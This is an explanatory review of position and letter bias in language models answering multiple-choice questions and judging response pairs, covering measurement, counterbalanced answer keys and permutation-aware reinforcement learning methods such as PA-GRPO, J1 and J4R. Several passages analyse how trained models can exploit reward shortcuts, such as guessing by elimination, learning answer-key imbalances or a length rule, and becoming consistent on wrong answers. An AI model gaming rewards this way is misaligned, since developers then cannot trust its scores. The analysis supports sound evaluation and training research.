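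They then estimated each model's letter prior from 5% of the questions and divided it out of the probabilities on the rest. On tests with at least four options, this reduced the skew by about a third on average but left the flip rate almost unchanged, because nearly as many answers started flipping as stopped. The correction was still useful, since it narrowed the spread of accuracy across correct positions from 16.7 to 9.6 points.

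Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points.

Both results come from first-token probabilities, so the exact figures may not apply to models that reason before they answer. Measuring the skew and the flip rate separately is still useful for checking a training run, because a rise in the skew points to a new letter or position preference, while a rise in the flip rate alone may only mean that the model has become less certain. Looking only at their product, the combined score, can mislead. When Ok and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the combined score and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in about one in six of the pairs where both changes were clear.

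Rotations also miss some flips. On the four-option tests for which the researchers tried all 24 orders, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% for the four rotations alone. But the models ranked almost identically under both methods, so rotations are good enough for comparing a model before and after training.

### Moving labels and places separately

To separate a letter preference from a place preference, the developer has to vary the order of the letters too, as Li and colleagues note about their own test. With four options, combining four rotations of the answer texts with four rotations of the letters gives 16 versions of each question, and each answer text appears once in every combination of letter and place.

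The developer can then count how often the model chooses each letter and each place, and see which set of counts is uneven. If both are uneven, the model has both preferences.

Replacing or removing the letters takes less work. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* labeled the answers to its legal questions with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits, again without showing the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first position 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time, so its avoidance of that position didn't depend on the label. It chose the last position 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of the time, so the labels did affect how strongly it favored that position. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) removed the labels from questions about images and found that answer order still affected the choices of models from three families.

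New labels can introduce new biases. *ABCD* (2026) warns against labels that already mean something, such as "X", which often marks a wrong answer. Punctuation also affects results. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that answer questions about images, using 48 combinations of labels and punctuation. They controlled for option order, but in the worst case one model's accuracy still changed by nearly 50 points between two formats. This is partly because some models read a bracket and a letter as a single token, so the letter never appears on its own.

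For this reason, the starting model should answer the same 16 versions as the trained one. If an unusual format affects both models equally, training did not cause the effect. If training strengthened a preference for D, the trained model's excess of D answers should be larger than the starting model's in most versions.

### Testing another subject

A position preference may disappear on the kind of question used in training but remain on others, so the last test should use a subject that the training set didn't cover. Mishra and colleagues used 50 MMLU questions from biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on an average of 27% of these questions after training with correct answers spread evenly across positions, and on 77% after training with the correct answer always at A.

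Fifty questions are plenty to detect a change that large, but they would usually miss a rise to 35%. A null result on a small test therefore doesn't show that the preference stayed within the training subject. The developer should also vary the number of options, so that D is not always last.

Responses that the checker can't read should be counted separately. If the model follows the answer format more reliably when it picks a particular letter, dropping unreadable responses without reporting them could hide a preference or create the appearance of one. Mishra and colleagues left their smallest Qwen model out of this test because most of its answers were unreadable.

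If the model favors A in the new subject, swapping the options, as in the career question, tests whether it was choosing A for the content. Comparing its written reasoning with the option it selects then helps distinguish a model that can no longer solve the questions from one that solves them and answers A anyway.

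## Counterbalancing the training data and the reward

When Gallup rotates the order of a question's options, order effects cancel out in the total, but each respondent's bias remains. Similarly, asking a trained model the same question with its options in several orders and combining the answers cancels out order effects but leaves the model as biased as before. The developer also has to generate the extra answers every time.

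This averaging helps mainly when the bias is large. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judge models graded responses on a five-point rubric whose points appeared in ten balanced orders. The averaged grades agreed better with human grades than grades from a fixed order did in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for the judges with the strongest position bias. The other four were inconclusive.

Counterbalancing means ordering the answer options so that each one appears equally often in each position. In training, always choosing A then no longer earns more reward than choosing any other letter, while knowing the answer still earns the reward every time. This counteracts an existing position preference in a model that knows something about the questions, but hardly affects one that guesses blindly.

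### Balanced keys and random keys

Test makers can even out an answer key by balancing it deliberately or by placing each correct answer at random. Bar-Hillel and Attali describe the balancing rules that Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation used until 1999. In a section of 25 four-option questions, each letter had to be correct four to nine times. No letter could be correct more than three times in a row, and every letter had to appear within any stretch of about a dozen questions. Only about 17% of random keys satisfy these rules and a further guideline that some short runs should remain.

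The makers of the SAT, the American college admission test, kept their policy for placing correct answers secret, so Bar-Hillel and Attali looked for patterns in ten published tests with 1,280 questions. No letter was correct more than three times in a row, although random placement would have produced about seven longer runs. In the five-option sections, the correct letter was the same as in the previous question 16% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. In all 30 short sections, every letter was correct at least once, which had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at random.

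Students can exploit a balanced answer key with what Bar-Hillel and Attali call the Underdog strategy. They answer the questions they can, count how often they used each letter, and give the least-used letter for all the rest. In the extreme case, if a five-question section uses each of five letters once, a student who knows four answers can work out the fifth without reading the question.

In simulations of the SAT's verbal sections, a student who knew 70% of the answers guessed correctly 28% of the time with this strategy, compared with 20% for random guessing. A student who knew only 10% had many more guesses to make but got 21% of them right, because the student had few reliable answers to count. The strategy added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score, depending on how much the student knew, which is about 50% more than the estimated benefit of coaching.

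If a program chooses each correct position independently and with equal probability, the positions of the other correct answers contain no information about the current one. Any guess based on position is then right with probability 1/k, where k is the number of options, even if the student knows how the program works. Test makers sometimes worry that long runs in random keys will unsettle students. Bar-Hillel and Attali tested this by placing the first seven correct answers of an experimental section at B, and found no sign that students started to avoid B.

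### What carries over to training

A model that sees one question per prompt can't use the Underdog strategy because it has no other answers to count. Bar-Hillel and Attali note that the strategy also fails in adaptive tests, where students can't go back to an earlier question.

The problem returns when a prompt contains several questions. Suppose each prompt has four questions whose correct letters are always A, B, C and D in some order. The model can read the letters it has already written, so after three confident answers it can choose the fourth by elimination, and the reward will reinforce this shortcut. Language models that write many questions in one response tend to spread out the correct letters, so the datasets they generate may contain such a pattern by accident.

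Balanced totals can also hide a link between the correct answer's position and something visible in the question. For example, a dataset might have four questions about each passage, always in the order definition, cause, date and exception. If a program assigns the correct positions A, B, C and D in turn, each letter is correct 25% of the time, but the answer to every definition question is A. A model could then earn every reward by recognizing the type of question. Position could also be linked to the question's topic or length. Choosing each correct position at random breaks these links, apart from small ones that arise by chance.

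Training gives developers one reason to prefer a balanced answer key to a random one. A model gets a reward after each answer and may see the same questions several times, so it can learn that a random key happens to have extra C answers, which a student can't do in an exam without feedback. In a random key for 1,000 four-option questions, the share of correct answers at A typically differs from 25% by about 1.4 percentage points, too little to matter much. With 100 questions, the typical difference is 4.3 points.

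Developers with small datasets can avoid an accidental surplus of one answer letter by preparing equal numbers of each letter and assigning them to the questions at random. The model can't exploit this balance as long as each prompt contains one question. Drawing new positions whenever a question is reused also prevents the model from learning an accidental surplus.

### One question in several orders

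Shuffling puts each question's options in only one order. Showing the model the same question in several orders balances the positions within that question but requires more responses. The table assumes four options, originally in the order ABCD, and eight responses per order.

| Design | Responses per question | Positions of each option | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random shuffle | 8 | Even only across many questions | Even only across many questions |
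| Four rotations | 32 | Each position once | A and C are never adjacent, nor are B and D |
| Four rotations plus the reverse order | 40 | One position twice, the others once | A and C are never adjacent, nor are B and D |
| All 24 orders | 192 | Each position six times | Every pairing equally often |

The planet question shows why rotation keeps most neighbors together:

1. Mercury, Earth, Saturn, Jupiter
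2. Earth, Saturn, Jupiter, Mercury
3. Saturn, Jupiter, Mercury, Earth
4. Jupiter, Mercury, Earth, Saturn

Jupiter comes directly after Saturn, its strongest distractor, in three of the four orders. A model that narrowed the list to these two and always took the later one would be right three times out of four. Shuffling each question's options before rotating them evens this out over the dataset, though not within a single question.

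A developer can balance both positions and neighbors with four carefully chosen orders. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each option in each position once and directly before every other option once. Statisticians call this a balanced Latin square, and it uses no more orders than rotation.

Rearranging the less likely options can change a model's answer even when the leading candidates stay in place. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested this with 20-option questions, each with three leading candidates. Rearranging only the candidates changed 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers, and rearranging only the other 17 options changed 15.3%. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 7.2% and 6.0%. The effect of rearranging the other options is probably smaller in four-option questions, which have far fewer of them.

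Adding the reverse order to the rotations makes the direction of neighboring pairs less predictable, but it also makes the positions uneven, because an option that started first comes last in two of the five orders. If a source file always stores the correct answer first, as GPQA's does, D will be correct 40% of the time and each other letter 20%. Shuffling the options beforehand prevents this too.

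Training on many option orders doesn't make a model ignore order completely. In *Prism-1* (2026), shuffling the options changed 11.9% of a Gemma model's answers and 20.0% of a Qwen model's. After three passes through training data with shuffled options, shuffling still changed 5.6% and 6.0%. Moving the options while keeping each one's letter changed 8.4% and 6.8%.

Sorting the options alphabetically can reduce the flip rate to zero, because the model always sees the same list. But this only hides the bias, since the model's answer may still depend on each option's position in the sorted list.

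### How PA-GRPO links the orders

Ordinary GRPO treats two orderings of a question's options as unrelated questions, so it never checks whether the answers agree. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) links the orderings with a four-step method called PA-GRPO.

1. The program builds a permutation group, which contains the four rotations and the reverse order of one question. The model answers each version eight times, giving 40 responses.
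2. The program translates each letter back into the content it stood for. In the second planet list above, C becomes Jupiter.
3. Each response earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong, with small adjustments for length and format. It then earns a consistency reward of +1 if it chose the most popular content among all 40 responses, and −1 if it didn't. If two options tie for most popular, every response gets −1.
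4. The program subtracts the mean reward of all 40 responses from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO would do this separately for each group of eight.

A judge comparing two responses can see them in only two orders. The program pairs each verdict from one order with a verdict from the other, and gives both a reward of +1 if they favor the same response or −1 if they don't.

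Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it with the answers in every possible order. For the four judging tests in the table, consistency is the share of pairs on which the model favored the same response in both orders. For the last three tests, all multiple choice, it is the average share of the 24 orders in which the model gave its most common answer.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
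|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 34.8% | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 22.6% | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 31.5% | 76.9% | 82.7% |
| GPQA | 40.0% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.5% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9% | 77.9% | 81.9% |

The GRPO model also trained on the reordered questions, with the same training budget, but as independent samples. The rise from 80.6% to 88.0% on MT-Bench therefore measures the effect of linking the orders when the data are already counterbalanced. No model trained on only one order, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the reordering itself contributed.

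The total gain looks larger than it is because the starting figure of 25.2% comes from a model that answered without written reasoning. In a fair comparison, training raised consistency from 68.2% to 88.0% when the model reasoned first, and from 25.2% to 85.5% when it did not.

Linking helped the larger Qwen3-32B less. Its consistency on MT-Bench was 83.4% before training, 90.6% after GRPO and 91.6% after PA-GRPO. On JudgeBench, it judged 43.4% of pairs correctly in both orders after PA-GRPO, slightly fewer than the 45.1% after GRPO.

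Zheng and colleagues also added the method's two new parts to GRPO separately. On MT-Bench, the consistency reward alone raised Llama's consistency from 80.6% to 83.1%, and the shared baseline alone raised it to 84.2%. On JudgeBench, accuracy was 48.2% with neither part, 48.0% with only the consistency reward, 49.3% with only the shared baseline, and 57.1% with both. The figures are averages over three training runs. It isn't clear why the combination helped so much more than either part alone.

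More orders brought little further benefit. Five worked better than four. Using all 24 raised the share of TinyMMLU questions on which the most common answer was correct from 75% to 77%, a difference of two of the benchmark's 100 questions, but took nearly five times as much computation.

During PA-GRPO training, letters and places always moved together, with A at the top of every list. The trained Llama model was still sensitive when Zheng and colleagues separated them:

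| Test | Only the letters change | Only the order changes | Usual reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8% | 66.9% | 87.2% |

On JudgeBench, consistency was 45.5% when the responses changed places but kept their letters, below the 50% expected from coin flips. On PreferenceBench, the model did much better on the usual reordering than on either unusual one, so part of what it learned seems specific to the format it trained on. Zheng and colleagues did not report these figures for the untrained model, so we can't tell whether training reduced its sensitivity to order alone.

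### Judges that train on both orders

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated some of these effects in *J1*, which used GRPO to train judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses. The main reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. They also tried a stricter consistency reward, which was 1 only if the judge was correct in both orders of the pair. Unlike PA-GRPO's consistency reward, it gave no credit for choosing the same wrong response both times.

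The table shows how often judges trained from Llama-3.1-8B were right in both orders, and how often their verdict flipped.

| Training | PPE Correctness, right in both | PPE Correctness, flips | JudgeBench, right in both | JudgeBench, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
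| Both orders, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

On PPE Correctness, training on both orders was hardly better than training on one random order. It helped more on JudgeBench, but that test has only 350 pairs, while PPE Correctness has about 12,700. The consistency reward had a clearer effect on PPE Correctness, where it cut flips by 8 points but slightly lowered accuracy in a single order, from 59.2% to 58.4%. The main J1 models are trained on both orders without this reward.

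Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect its verdict. It gave the better response a higher score on 53.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs and tied on 9.4%. With ties broken at random, the judge would be right 58.5% of the time, about as often as the pairwise judges in a single order. Separate scoring therefore made the verdicts much more consistent but not noticeably more accurate.

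Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *J4R*, which has no consistency reward. The judge gives 16 verdicts in each order, and each earns 1 for choosing the better response, plus or minus 0.5 for format. The advantage is the sum of two terms:

A = (r − mean of all 32) / SD of all 32 + (r − mean of own 16) / SD of own 16

Suppose the judge always follows the format and is right on 12 of 16 attempts in one order and 4 of 16 in the other. The term shared by both orders gives every correct verdict +1. The separate terms add +0.58 to each correct verdict in the first order and +1.73 in the second. The totals are +1.58 and +2.73, so correct verdicts get more reinforcement in the order the judge usually gets wrong.

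Starting from an existing 7-billion-parameter judge, Xu, Zhou and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on JudgeBench:

| Training | Right in both orders | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% |
| One order per pair, balanced key | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| Both orders as separate questions | 51.1% | 76.0% |
| Both orders as separate questions, double training time | 51.7% | 77.7% |
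| Shared term only | 49.1% | 69.4% |
| Both terms | 56.9% | 81.1% |

The gain from using both terms also appeared on *J4R*'s own test of 1,483 pairs, so it is unlikely to be specific to JudgeBench. But it depended on the number of verdicts per pair. On the larger test, the judge was right in both orders 40.7% of the time with 24 verdicts and 45.0% with 32, and 64 brought no further gain. Such a sudden jump may partly be due to variation between training runs.

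The shared term alone had almost no effect here, whereas a shared baseline alone helped PA-GRPO. There is little theoretical reason to expect a large effect. In a large group, subtracting a different average from every reward doesn't change the average direction of the policy gradient, so the shared mean alone doesn't create an incentive for consistency, whereas a consistency reward does so directly. The shared mean does change how noisy the updates are, and the shared standard deviation changes how much each order counts. Either change could help or hurt, depending on the data and training settings.

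Counterbalancing also matters when a judge supplies the reward for another model. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), a judge compared pairs of images to train an image generator. When the judge saw each pair in only one order, the image shown first won 62.5% of the time. Images generated earlier in a group were shown first more often, so the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in the group to 0.376 for the last. When the judge saw each pair in both orders, the average reward stayed at 0.50 across the group.

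The generator trained on the one-order reward finished 3.84 points behind the other generator. The bias probably just added noise to the updates, as with a judge of written responses, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

### When the consistent answer is wrong

A reward for consistency could strengthen an answer that is consistent but wrong. This is a known problem when a model is trained without stored answers and is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own responses. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which training makes a wrong answer more common because it is already the most common, while correct responses receive no reward. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging variety equally among all answers can keep the correct one among the samples, but can't overturn a wrong majority.

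PA-GRPO's stored answers limit the danger. The table shows the reward for each kind of response, ignoring length and format. The weight λ multiplies the consistency reward, and Zheng and colleagues normally set it to 1.

| Response | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the majority | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, against the majority | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, with the majority | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
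| Wrong, against the majority | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

When the majority is wrong, a correct response earns 2 − 2λ more than a majority response, which is zero at the normal setting of λ = 1. Suppose 24 of the 40 responses to the planet question choose Saturn, 12 choose Jupiter, the correct answer, and 4 choose Mercury or Earth. The Saturn and Jupiter responses all get an advantage of +0.33, while the other four get −3.0. Without the consistency reward, the Jupiter responses would get +1.53 and all the others −0.65.

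Training then eliminates Mercury and Earth but does not favor Jupiter over Saturn. If only those two answers remain and the model still prefers Saturn, every response has a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing more about planets from the question. Any remaining updates come from differences in length and format.

Adding the reverse order to the four rotations can reward a wrong answer. A model that always answers A chooses the option stored last in two of the five versions and each of the other options in one, so the last option becomes the majority answer even if it is wrong. With only the four rotations, the options would tie and no response would earn the consistency reward.

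Zheng and colleagues partly avoided the problem by training only on questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered inconsistently when they reordered the options. This removed the questions the model already got consistently wrong, but it doesn't prevent the model from settling on a wrong answer later.

Consistency rewards also favor any rule based on content, including bad ones. The table shows the average rewards, under a balanced key, for three judges that can't tell which of two responses is better.

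| Judge's habit | Correctness only | PA-GRPO, λ = 1 | J1's consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first slot | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Flips a coin each time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the longer response, right half the time | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 |

Both consistency rewards discourage a judge from favoring one position even when it can't tell which answer is better, which a balanced answer key alone does not do. But both give the highest reward for following the length rule, so a developer could replace a position bias with a length bias and see consistency rise.

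From the published results, we can check what happened to verdicts that stopped flipping. The next table compares training on both orders as separate questions with the corresponding linked method. The J1 rows compare both orders with and without the consistency reward, and the PA-GRPO rows are for Llama-3.1-8B. Changes are in percentage points.

| Method and test | Flipped | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
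|---|---|---|---|
| PA-GRPO, MT-Bench | −7.4 | +6.3 | +1.1 |
| PA-GRPO, JudgeBench | −2.2 | +4.2 | −2.0 |
| PA-GRPO, PreferenceBench | −2.1 | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| PA-GRPO, RewardBench | −5.8 | +0.8 | +5.0 |
| J1, PPE Correctness | −8.1 | +4.8 | +3.3 |
| J1, JudgeBench | −1.7 | +3.4 | −1.7 |
| J4R, JudgeBench | −5.1 | +5.7 | −0.6 |
| J4R, ReasoningJudgeBench | −8.9 | +6.2 | +2.7 |

The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose in all eight comparisons, so linking did more than make wrong verdicts consistent. But the share judged wrongly in both orders also rose in four of them. On RewardBench, most of PA-GRPO's gain in consistency came from consistently wrong verdicts. PA-GRPO rewards agreement even when both verdicts are wrong, which may have contributed. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because J1 and J4R don't reward wrong agreement and also show increases. When a judge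 stops changing its verdict with the order on a pair it can't judge reliably, it will sometimes settle on the worse response.

Doubling λ gives some support to the objection. On MT-Bench, it raised consistency from 88.0% to 88.6% but lowered the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 71.7% to 70.5%. The share judged wrongly in both orders did not rise on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when majority votes can replace stored answers, and looks at errors over a whole batch instead of one question at a time. Unrelated mistakes on different questions should partly cancel out, but mistakes that share a cause, such as a rule of choosing the longer response, would push many updates in the same direction.

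A developer can reduce the risk by setting λ below 1, so that a correct response always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, or by rewarding agreement only when both answers are correct, as J1 does. Comparing these two rewards on the same model and data would show whether PA-GRPO does any harm by rewarding agreement on wrong answers.

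## How position biases in models differ from those in people

Rotating the options helps correct for position bias in both people and models. This is poor evidence that their biases are alike, because rotation would cancel a preference for one position whatever its cause.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2023 study by Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested whether changes to survey questions that are known to sway people also sway models. They gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions, looking for response-order effects, acquiescence and other known biases. According to a summary by Hasan and colleagues, the models generally did not reproduce the human pattern. Training on human preferences made them less sensitive to the changes that sway people, but more sensitive to changes such as typing errors, which people usually ignore.

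Most other comparisons are analogies. For example, a researcher finds that a model favors the last option and points out that people do the same in telephone polls.

### First, last or anything but D

People tend to favor early options in lists they read and late options in lists they hear. A model gets its options as text, so if it behaved like a human reader, it would favor the early ones.

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and repeated each version 25 times. When they reversed the options, moving the first to the end, all nine models chose that option more often, by 5% to about 2,000%. The questions used rating scales, where nearly all order effects in people instead favor the points presented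 first.

This comparison is only partly direct, because the questions came from a human survey but the human pattern came from other studies. The models also could have been favoring high numbers instead of the last place. According to the paper's description, the numbers stayed in order while the answers moved, so the last answer would always have had the highest number. In the paper's worked example, however, each answer kept its number.

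*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also found that a small model, Phi-3-mini, favored later options. Flipping the scale moved its average answer by about 0.20 on a normalized scale, while the paper describes the effects in human surveys as modest.

Models differ in which answer position they favor. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*, from the European AI research network ELLIS, tested 43 models on the American Community Survey and found a bias toward answers labeled A. In *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favored the last. With five options, Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned toward the middle. Models also differ in whether they favor "yes" or "no".

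In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) found that some models did worse when the correct answer was at D, much like the applicants in the Colombian entrance exams. They took 899 questions from Chilean exams for teachers and swapped the correct answer into each of the four positions. D was always the last option, so the test can't show whether the models avoided the letter or the position. Each prompt also began with three solved examples, which were the same for every question in a subject. If D was rarely the answer in these examples, they could have encouraged the models to avoid it.

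Chilean teachers have taken the same exams, but their results are not available for individual questions, which prevents a direct comparison with models.

Whether people read or hear the options is a reasonable predictor of the direction of their position bias. Models have no common direction, so the only reliable way to find a particular model's bias is to test that model in the format of interest.

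### What the letters explain

Much of the early evidence on causes comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, a 30-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always at A and 41.2% when it was always at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest with the answer at C (74.2%) and lowest with it at D (60.9%).

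To test whether models favor certain letters or certain positions, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one experiment and removed them in another. They grouped questions by the correct letter and measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with ordinary lists and 5.1 with shuffled letters. Shuffling should have mostly averaged out any preference for a position, because each letter could then appear anywhere in the list. Without letters, the figure fell to 1.0. The researchers concluded that the bias came mainly from a preference for certain letters.

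Removing the letters also changed the task, which could explain some of the reduction. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out its chosen option, and for the other models the researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts. The remaining place bias was small in some models and still pronounced in others. For two Llama 2 models, the total bias rose slightly on two of the benchmarks.

Label bias has no obvious counterpart in Gallup's telephone polls, where the interviewer reads the options without letters. Exam options do have letters, but normally in order, so a student who avoids D may be avoiding either the letter or the last position.

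Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, suggests another cause of position bias that people don't share. Standard language models process text in one direction, so each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model therefore processes option A without information about B, C or D, but processes D with information about all three. A person can go back and reconsider A after reading D.

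This asymmetry could make order matter, but it can't explain which position a model favors. All 20 models that Zheng and colleagues tested have it, yet their preferences differed. Preferences varied even among models of different sizes trained on the same data, so a simple imbalance in the data isn't enough to explain them either.

### Size, language and reasoning

The broadest recent evidence covers models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, then C, then D. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions. Every column after the first comes from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

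| Model | English, letter only | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
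| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. When the models answer with only a letter, the smallest has the largest gap, but the other results don't fit the conclusion well. Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4, the largest model with a known size, also has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B. The advantage of size is clearer when the models reason first.

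Most models had larger gaps outside English, but the pattern varied between models. Qwen3-32B had almost no gap in Chinese and a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic, while GPT-5.2 had its largest gap in Chinese. The tests in these languages used 1,425 questions each, so chance could explain a gap of a point or two but not one of 20 or 30. A developer who checks a model only in English could miss a severe bias in another language.

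Examples in the prompt could also make the bias worse. With five solved questions in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's gap grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points when it answered with a letter. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in these examples may be unevenly distributed. If so, a skewed answer key can influence a model even without training, although the effect would end with the prompt.

Li and colleagues also tested models in thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across answer positions. DeepSeek-V4 had little bias to remove, and its accuracy dropped slightly. The researchers describe thinking models as almost immune to position bias, but their multiple-choice evidence comes from only these two models, both from one company.

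*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* supports the same conclusion for other models. Shuffling the options of 1,037 law school admission questions made GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro switch between right and wrong answers on about 1% of the questions or fewer. But these models answered about 98% or 99% of the questions correctly, which left little room for a bias to show.

Larger models can be more biased than smaller ones in the related task of writing multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, some larger models distributed the correct answers less evenly across positions than smaller models did. Versions trained to reason did somewhat better.

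The task can change the direction of the bias. In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, models generally did best when the correct answer came first. When the models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, most did best if that document was near the beginning or the end. This resembles the advantage of the first and last dishes on a menu, but only by analogy.

### Testing satisficing as an explanation

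Satisficing theory predicts larger order effects when questions are harder and respondents are less able. Both conditions have counterparts in models. Rupprecht and colleagues found that answers usually became less stable as response scales got longer, and that the largest models they tested were among the most stable. Size was not the only factor, since reversing the options affected Mistral-7B about as little as it affected Gemini 1.5 Pro.

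But a fixed preference would produce the same pattern even if the model saved no effort. If a model always gave A twice the weight of any other letter, and its knowledge multiplied the weight of the correct option, it would score as follows on four-option questions.

| Accuracy without the preference | Correct answer at A | Correct answer elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 42.9% | 23.8 points |
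| 90% | 94.7% | 87.1% | 7.6 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.8 points |

The preference is the same in every row, but it matters less as knowledge increases. Larger effects on hard questions or in weak models could therefore come from either satisficing or a simple label bias.

Models can also be biased when a choice has no correct answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models reliably rejected investments that were worse in both respects. But when both options were identical, so that more effort could not have found a better answer, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 31B strongly favored one label.

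A more basic problem with the idea of saved effort is that a model that must answer with a single letter does about the same amount of computation for an easy question as for a hard one of the same length. It can't skip the work and answer early, as a tired respondent can.

Li used this kind of prompt to have three Llama models sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, then changed the letters, the order or the wording. Between 5% and 25% of the answers changed, and the largest model changed the fewest. Li compares this to satisficing. The comparison helps researchers find answers they shouldn't trust, but it doesn't explain why those answers are unreliable.

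The parts of the theory that would distinguish it from a fixed preference have no good counterparts in models:

- **Fatigue.** People satisfice more late in a long survey. A model that gets each question in a separate request has no earlier questions to tire it.
- **Politeness.** People may agree with an interviewer out of courtesy. Models can learn to be agreeable from human ratings, which might affect yes/no answers, but choosing A is no more polite than choosing C.
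- **Hearing.** People forget spoken options and can't control the interviewer's pace. A model still has the whole list available when it answers, so a preference for the last option needs another explanation.

### Whether written reasoning counts as effort

Written reasoning is a better candidate for a model's equivalent of human effort, because a model can write more or less of it. The smaller gaps after step-by-step prompts fit this idea, as do the results of *More Bias, Less Bias* (2025), where models became less sensitive to option order when they wrote reasons for every option before choosing. Under satisficing theory, much the same approach should help a person who tends to stop at the first acceptable answer.

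Other results fit less well. In 2023, step-by-step prompts hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the spread in its accuracy from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU but leaving it at about 3.3 on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Buchanan and Foster found that written reasoning increased or reversed the position bias in four small models. In the LSAT study, the small models whose answers often changed after shuffling had written full chains of reasoning, in the same format as a much larger model. Even when the order stayed fixed, they gave the same answer five times in a row on fewer than half the questions.

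Comparing long and short responses can also mislead. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied a different bias, in which a model's values influence its numerical estimates. For Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine questions. But models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side they disfavored, so the first estimate may have affected the length, rather than the length reducing the bias. Turning thinking on and off in the same model, as Li and colleagues did with DeepSeek, avoids this problem.

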